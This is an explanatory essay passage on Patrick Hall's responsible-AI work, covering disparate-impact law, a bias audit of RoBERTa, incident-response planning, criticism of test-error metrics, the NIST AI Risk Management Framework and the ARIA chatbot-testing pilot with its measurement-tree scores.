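The legal pressure to do all this has weakened since the 2021 paper. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement against disparate impact. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the disparate impact test for unintended discrimination from Regulation B. Litigants had already disputed whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. A credit card lender with a ratio of 0.70 now faces much less risk of federal enforcement, though disparate treatment remains illegal.

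Mortgage lenders and employers have more reason to keep testing. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and Congress wrote that standard into employment law in 1991. An executive order can't overturn a Supreme Court ruling or a statute, so people who believe a model has harmed them can still sue under these laws. States can also enforce their own laws against discrimination.

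In the Fiddler interview, Hall said that market pressure is the main obstacle to responsible AI and that regulation is what most promotes it. If he is right, fewer credit card lenders will now look for less discriminatory models, even though the technical methods are as good as before.

### Auditing a language model

A language model can be harder to audit for bias than a credit model because it may have no obvious favourable outcome to compare between groups until somebody gives it a task. BNH.AI faced this problem when it helped IQT Labs audit RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. IQT Labs is part of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. According to IQT Labs (2022), its team searched the AI Incident Database for earlier failures of language models and used them to work out who might be harmed and how. BNH.AI helped define categories of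 bias and plan the tests.

The team imagined a user who wants a list of all the people named in a pile of documents. Fischer's *Interrogating RoBERTa* describes how they took 13 English-language novels and replaced the characters' names with names common in other languages, including Russian, Arabic and Finnish. They compared how often the model recognised the names. For this test they used a multilingual version of RoBERTa, according to IQT Labs' *Saisiyat Is Where It Is At*.

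To the team's surprise, the model showed no significant bias for most languages. It did worse only on names in Saisiyat, a language of northern Taiwan. The team concluded that the model relied more on familiar fragments of names than on grammar or context, a weakness that attackers could exploit. The wider audit also found that RoBERTa tended to associate rare names with negative sentiment. It uncovered two security flaws in software that data scientists use to run such models, and the developers have since fixed both flaws.

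The test covered a small part of what could go wrong. The team needed more than a dozen languages to find the weakness, and the world has over 7,000. The novels were in English, so the results are little evidence of how well the model finds names in Russian or Arabic text.

Hall described the lessons of this work in an O'Reilly article, *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias*. According to We Count's summary, the lessons were that bias has causes other than data, that the rules for AI audits are unfinished, and that AI will probably come to have audits and risk management tools like those used in nuclear power and aviation. The RoBERTa results fit the second lesson, because no standard specified how many languages would be enough.

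### Planning for incidents

In *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), Burt and Hall advise companies to plan for failure, since no set of tests can find every fault. They count a wrong prediction as an AI incident if it could cause harm, even when no attacker is involved. Every credit model makes wrong predictions, so a company needs a way to decide which incidents deserve a large response. Burt and Hall suggest considering the incident's materiality and how well the company has prepared. A wrong reading from a tumour-detecting model is less dangerous if a radiologist also reviews the images.

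Burt and Hall want companies to decide in advance who will respond to an incident, what those people will do and how they will inform management. They also want companies to keep an inventory of their systems, monitor them for unusual behaviour, test their security and document each one, including what it would cost to switch it off. They advise involving lawyers early, because an incident may create liability or a duty to notify regulators. They also recommend interpretable models, since responders can't easily repair a model they don't understand.

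The 2023 book organizes this advice into six phases borrowed from computer security. They would apply if, for example, a software update made the bank's system record on-time payments as two months late and the default model started cutting off reliable customers.

1. **Preparation.** Before any incident, the bank sets aside a budget, names the person who may switch off the model and rehearses a realistic failure.
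2. **Identification.** Monitoring shows a sudden rise in late payments, or customers appeal. Staff alert the people named in the plan.
3. **Containment.** The bank stops the model from cutting more credit and limits the immediate harm, for instance by restoring customers' credit. It also checks whether the false records have reached other systems.
4. **Eradication.** Engineers correct the fault. Until they finish, a simple set of trusted rules can replace the model.
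5. **Recovery.** The bank confirms that the model performs as well as its documents say it did before the incident, and adds a check on incoming payment data.
6. **Lessons learned.** Staff improve the response plan. If nobody knew who could switch off the model at night, the new plan names someone.

Hall and his co-authors recommend such a plan even to small companies that can't afford full model risk management. Hall also finds incidents useful for persuading people. He told Fiddler that colleagues may disagree about what fairness means but can agree that they don't want to hurt people or cost the company money. This approach works less well for disparate impact, because people who disagree about fairness may disagree about whether a ratio of 0.70 is an incident.

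### When checking becomes paperwork

A company can complete every document and review without making its models any safer, and New York City's experience suggests that this is a realistic worry. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent bias audit. *Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits and concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Hall had mentioned the same law to Fiddler as a sign that regulation would speed up responsible AI.

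The interviews are about audits required by law, so they don't directly test Hall's full programme. But the book already warns that professional standards for auditors barely exist, and that weak audits may become "tech-washing exercises" that certify harmful systems.

Hall argues that the people who check models need money and power. He told Fiddler that he often meets directors of responsible AI who have no staff or budget and report to the head of technology, an arrangement he considers useless. He thinks validators should be as skilled as developers and have equal standing, and that companies must pay them properly for tedious work. For small companies, the book reduces the requirements to a test by someone who did not build the model, a review of legal and internal obligations, and a formal sign-off for important systems.

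This is a sensible answer, but a company that only wants to look safe has little reason to adopt it. An outsider could ask how often the reviewers have delayed, changed or rejected a model. A long record of approvals with no such cases would suggest the reviews are mostly paperwork.

### Models that a company rents

Hall's programme assumes that the company can examine the model, its training data and its intended use. A bank that rents a general-purpose model may be unable to see the training data or retrain the model, and the vendor may change it without involving the bank. Staff may use the model for hundreds of tasks, so no single error rate describes it. An agent could also do something harmful before anyone reviews its output.

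IQT Labs ran into an early version of this difficulty when it audited RoBERTa. Its previous audit, with legal advice from Burt and Hall, had examined FakeFinder, a tool for detecting fake videos. Because FakeFinder had a clear purpose, the team could show that it reliably detected only face swaps and that it had a racial bias. RoBERTa, by contrast, could become part of almost any tool. Andrea Brennen, who led the work, compared judging its ethics in the abstract to judging the ethics of a hammer, and expected the team to audit finished tools in future.

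This suggests that a bank should list and rank each use of a rented model separately. A tool that drafts marketing text and one that summarises loan applications would get different levels of review, even if both run on the same model. Monitoring, appeals and incident plans still work, because they depend on what happens to customers. The bank can limit what an agent may do without approval, much like the book's limits on developers' permission to release software. Documenting the training data or searching for a less discriminatory version is much harder without the vendor's help.

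In 2023, Hall told Fiddler that generative AI "is not for decision making", because it produces a likely continuation of a text and was not trained to make decisions. He also doubted that large organisations could use it for high-risk work, given the controls they would need.

Hall's reply is a good warning against trusting fluent answers. But a model's training objective doesn't determine how well it makes decisions, and someone following Hall's programme would normally judge those decisions by testing the model in its intended use. The reply also gives little help to a company that has already chosen to use agents, since agents have to make decisions to do their work.

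## Measuring AI in use and the criticism of hype

Hall asked companies to judge models by their results in use long before chatbots became popular. In 2015 he urged data scientists to follow the scientific method so that their field would not become "a stale marketing term", according to SAS's *Keep the science in data science, please* (2015). He explained his reasons in more detail in 2016.

### What a test score leaves out

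Hall (2016), in *The preoccupation with test error in applied machine learning*, responds to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that accuracy on test data is the criterion for judging a model. That criterion works if new customers resemble the test customers and the modellers haven't tuned the model to the test data. Hall thinks businesses often break both conditions. He had also seen organisations choose models purely because of hype, often based on a blog post with impressive test results.

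The tuning happens because modellers who get a poor test score usually change something, retrain the model and test it again on the same data. Suppose the bank builds 100 versions of its default model, and each would be wrong about 16% of customers in the long run. With 2,000 test customers, luck typically moves each measured error rate by about 0.8 percentage points. If the versions made unrelated mistakes, the luckiest of the 100 would score about 14%, and the bank would choose it for an advantage that doesn't exist. (Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the illusion would be smaller.)

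Test data also go out of date as competitors enter the market, promotions expire and people change their habits.

Hall's main objection is that test error is only a stand-in for what a business wants, which is to make money. The bank's default model wrongly flags 160 reliable customers and misses 160 defaulters, an error rate of 16%. If cutting off a reliable customer costs the bank $200 and missing a defaulter costs $5,000, these mistakes cost $832,000. A version that wrongly flagged 300 customers and missed 100 defaulters would have a higher error rate, 20%, but its mistakes would cost only $560,000.

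The bank could do this sum with test data if it knew both costs. But it can't know in advance how customers will react when it cuts their credit. Some may move to another bank, and others may fall behind on their payments because they have lost their reserve. Hall therefore recommends A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns some customers to the new model and the rest to the current one, then compares the results. Companies that recommend products to online shoppers had been doing this for years.

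An A/B test exposes real people to a model that may be bad, so companies still need test data to screen out the worst models first. Hall accepts that test error is often the best guess available before release. A bigger problem is that he uses money as the criterion. He counts the 160 reliable customers only as a loss to the bank of $200 each, which leaves out harm to the customers themselves, as the 2011 banking guidance also does.

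By 2022 he had changed his priorities. In *Keeping Science in Data Science with Patrick Hall*, an interview on the podcast Pondering AI, he ranks safety first, legality second, real-world performance third and performance on test data fourth.

### Writing down the hypothesis first

In the same interview Hall says that much of what people call data science isn't science. A typical team puts whatever data it has into a black box and checks the result on another sample of the same data. He wants the team to write down a hypothesis about the model's intended effect in the real world, and not change it later to make the results look better. The bank's hypothesis might be that the default model will reduce losses by 10% within a year without cutting off more reliable customers than the current rules do. The team should then use a transparent model if it can, and run an actual test, such as an A/B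 test.

Hall blames some of the bad practice on the McNamara fallacy, which he describes as the belief that data-driven and automated decisions are better than other kinds. The term refers to Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War. Hall responds that machine learning learns about data, and about people only as far as the data represent them accurately.

For example, software that rates job applicants from a video of their faces might predict recruiters' ratings in the test data almost perfectly. But if the recruiters were wrong about who would do the job well, the software will be wrong too, and the error won't show up in the test score. In that case the software lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its makers say it measures.

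Hall helped write SP 1270, NIST's 2022 guidance on AI bias. He told Pondering AI that it essentially calls reading emotions from faces mostly pseudoscience, because people's expressions vary with culture, age and even the time of day, though he allowed that someone might make it work one day. SP 1270 covers systemic bias, such as institutions' treatment of minorities; human bias, such as the tendency to stick to the first number one sees; and statistical bias. Collecting more records of the same kind can help with some statistical bias, but it would only give hiring software more examples of recruiters' mistakes.

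### Chatbots and existential risk

Although Hall criticised AI hype, he also saw value in generative AI. In Pondering AI's *Regulatory Progress & Pitfalls w/ Patrick Hall* in late 2023, he called it important and transformative, and said he required his students to write with ChatGPT because it made them better writers. He doubted that it did the same for experts. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because its developer invested in safety and reliability. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had released a few months earlier, soon made antisemitic statements. Comparing the two doesn't establish that safety work caused the difference, since ChatGPT was also more capable.

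Hall was much less careful about the idea that AI could cause human extinction. He called it "nonsense" and marketing, and said that nuclear weapons and climate change would kill people long before AI did. He also feared that the subject was diverting attention and resources from present harms. This may be a fair complaint about priorities, but a company's motive for publicising a risk doesn't settle whether the risk is real. Hall's demand for evidence from AI in use is also little help with a disaster that people would have to prevent before it had ever happened.

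### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

For "real adult" advice, Hall referred listeners to banking, aviation and medical device rules and to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, which NIST published in January 2023, divides the work into four functions:

1. **Govern.** The bank decides who answers for its default model and how much risk it will accept.
2. **Map.** It records what the model is for, who uses it and whom it could harm.
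3. **Measure.** It tests and monitors the model for those harms, with numbers where possible and with other evidence, such as interviews, where not.
4. **Manage.** It decides which risks to deal with first, acts on them and prepares for incidents.

Govern applies throughout, and the bank repeats the other three as the model and its uses change. The framework doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum adverse impact ratio, so two banks could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

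In 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the four functions to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers risks such as confidently stated falsehoods. Hall lists the framework and the profile among his publications, but NIST names only itself as the author of both, so readers can't tell which parts are his.

The framework is voluntary. Hall said in 2023 that businesses have no incentive to accept demanding risk management, and advised people inside companies to start with the basics, such as their existing legal duties. In August 2026, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* cited the earlier framework's call for testing and proposed a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

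### NIST's pilot of testing with people

NIST had begun a more direct attempt to put the Measure function into practice in May 2024, with a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Hall is a named author of its main documents, including the pilot report. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The applications were chatbots for three everyday tasks, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

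- **TV Spoilers.** The chatbot discusses a television series without giving away the plot. This stands in for keeping private or dangerous information secret.
- **Meal Planner.** It suggests meals that fit the user's diet. This stands in for the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder.** It helps to plan a trip. This stands in for the risk that AI confidently states falsehoods.

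NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its rules, for instance by getting it to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used it as they normally might, for as long as they liked. The red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators answered questions about the conversations.

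The annotators worked through 508 dialogues. NIST (2025) reports that, before calibration, they considered 741 times whether a chatbot had broken its rules, and in 111 cases (15%) they couldn't tell.

### How a measurement tree works

To combine these results, the team used a measurement tree, which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, define as a metric in the form of a tree. The data are at the leaves, and each higher node summarises the nodes directly below it:

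v(n) = F_n(v(c_1), …, v(c_k))

Here v(n) is the value at node n, c_1 to c_k are the nodes below it, and F_n is the summary function the designers chose for that node. For example, four leaves might have the values 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the designers group the first two and the last two and take averages, both groups get 2 and so does the top of the tree. If they take the maximum at each step, the groups get 3 and 2, and the top gets 3. The designers' choice of function changes the result, but the tree at least makes that choice visible.

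The pilot's trees produce a Contextual Robustness Index, which is meant to measure how well an application keeps working across real situations. The pilot version covers only validity and reliability, not fairness, privacy or security. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

For the meal planner, annotators judged the model testing on five questions. They gave 9.00 for failing to work as claimed, 7.00 for answers that didn't address the request, 5.33 for broken rules, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for likely user dissatisfaction. The average is the model testing score:

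(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30

For red teaming and field testing, the tree averages the annotators' score and the users' own score. In field testing these were 3.56 and 2.03, which gives 2.80. At the top, the tree takes the maximum of the three kinds of testing. Greenberg and colleagues published these scores for three of the applications:

| Risk score | Travel planner | TV summaries | Meal planner |
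|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

If the top-level score were an average instead of a maximum, the meal planner would score 4.16, not 6.30. Taking the maximum prevents two good results from hiding a dangerous one, but it also makes the least reliable of the three scores the overall score if that one is the highest. This may have happened with the meal planner, whose 6.30 comes from a small sample. NIST lists only eight model testing prompts for this task, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one that asks for them "the more raw, the better".

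The meal planner's overall score therefore comes entirely from the one kind of testing that involved no ordinary users, although NIST set up ARIA to study what happens when people use AI. The people who used the meal planner gave it a low risk score. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that these users may have missed problems that the annotators saw, that the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The pilot results are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

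The results still give Hall's argument some support. The travel planner and the TV application looked safer in model testing than in field testing, while the meal planner looked much worse. Part of the difference arises because annotators answered extra questions about red teaming and field testing, but it remains on the five questions that all three kinds of testing share. On those questions, the travel planner averages 0.72 in model testing and 2.13 in field testing, while the meal planner averages 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in field testing. If the pattern holds in larger samples, a company can't correct a scripted test just by assuming it is too optimistic.

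Some of the extra questions may not measure much. In field testing, annotators rated the amount of low-value information at 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for three models, each doing a different task. Either all three applications gave about the same amount of low-value information, or the question doesn't distinguish between them.

### Why the scores can't rank models

Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the pilot scores to rank models. Each column of the table shows a different model doing a different task, and the scores have no margins of error, so it's unclear whether 2.88 and 3.39 differ by more than chance. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also says that ARIA isn't designed for oversight or certification, so a company that advertised a low score as proof of safety would be misusing it.

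Even with margins of error, two trees may have no clear order. Greenberg and colleagues rank one tree below another only if both have the same structure and summary functions and no node in the first is higher than the matching node in the second. Suppose one meal planner scores 2.0 in red teaming and 4.5 in field testing, and a rival scores 3.0 in both, where lower scores are better. The first resists attackers better and the rival serves ordinary users better, so neither ranks below the other. A leaderboard that averaged the scores would put the rival ahead, 3.0 to 3.25, and hide the first planner's better resistance to attackers.

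The pilot also departed from Hall's rule about fixing the hypothesis in advance, because NIST decided which questions would count towards validity and reliability only after the testing. This is forgivable in a trial of a new method, and NIST plans to match the questions to what it wants to measure when it designs future evaluations. It is also working on margins of error and on weighting some questions more than others.

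### Effects beyond the conversation

In the position paper *Reality Check*, Hall and his co-authors argue that AI evaluation should go much further than first-order effects, such as whether a chatbot's answer is accurate (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). They also want to measure second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using AI. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, mostly measure first-order effects. A model may also have seen a benchmark's questions in training, and developers may tune models to score well on it.

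A benchmark can check whether the meal planner's recipes contain nuts, but it can't show whether users with allergies stop reading labels because they have come to trust the chatbot. The pilot couldn't show this either, since its data consisted of conversations and questionnaires. Participants said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but their answers are a poor guide to what they later ate.

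Schwartz and colleagues want field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system repeatedly over days or weeks, with random assignment to reduce bias. Greenberg and colleagues used data from 19 field testers. Schwartz and colleagues don't report a field test of their own. They concede that such tests are slow and expensive, and that even feedback from thousands of people wouldn't automatically reveal effects on the economy or democracy.

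Random assignment would also fill a gap in the pilot, which didn't compare the meal planner with anything people might use instead. Without that comparison, no one can tell from a risk score of 2.80 whether the chatbot plans safer meals than a cookbook. Hall's A/B tests, by contrast, compare a new model with the one already in use. In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which Hall co-wrote. It describes the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for people who want to plan their own.

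### Testing AI on paid work

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, came closer to testing AI in use. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this figure doesn't reflect what they can do now.

In 2022 Hall advised companies to invest in AI that helps their staff rather than AI that replaces them, because he thought it "incredibly difficult" to build a system that makes better decisions than people. Such advice weakens as agents improve, so a company should check it against current systems. The index tests agents working alone, so it doesn't address his doubt that chatbots help experts.

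The index supports his view of what counts as evidence because its tasks are real paid work, which is much closer to use than exam questions are. But it leaves out some of what a client would need to know. Even if an agent did half of 100 such projects acceptably, the client would have to find out which half. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, the agent saves little time. A slightly clumsy logo and a dangerously wrong engineering drawing also count as equal failures in the percentage.

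A single success rate can also hide whether a model is reliable enough for a job. A model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries will get five in a row right only 86% of the time. The first figure is the relevant one for a bank that reads each customer's document once, while the second matters for an agent that must read five documents correctly to finish a job. This supports Hall's warning that a good score may be weak evidence of performance in a particular use. But a benchmark that repeats its questions could reveal some of this unreliability before release.

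Success on freelance projects doesn't show whether AI systems treat people fairly or legally, so a bank would still have to test for that itself.

Speed is also a problem for Hall's approach. NIST ran the two phases of its pilot in October and December 2024 and published the report in November 2025. By the time the results of a large field test are published, companies may have replaced the models it tested. The A/B tests that Hall recommended in 2016 are less affected, because a company can run a new one whenever it wants to change models.
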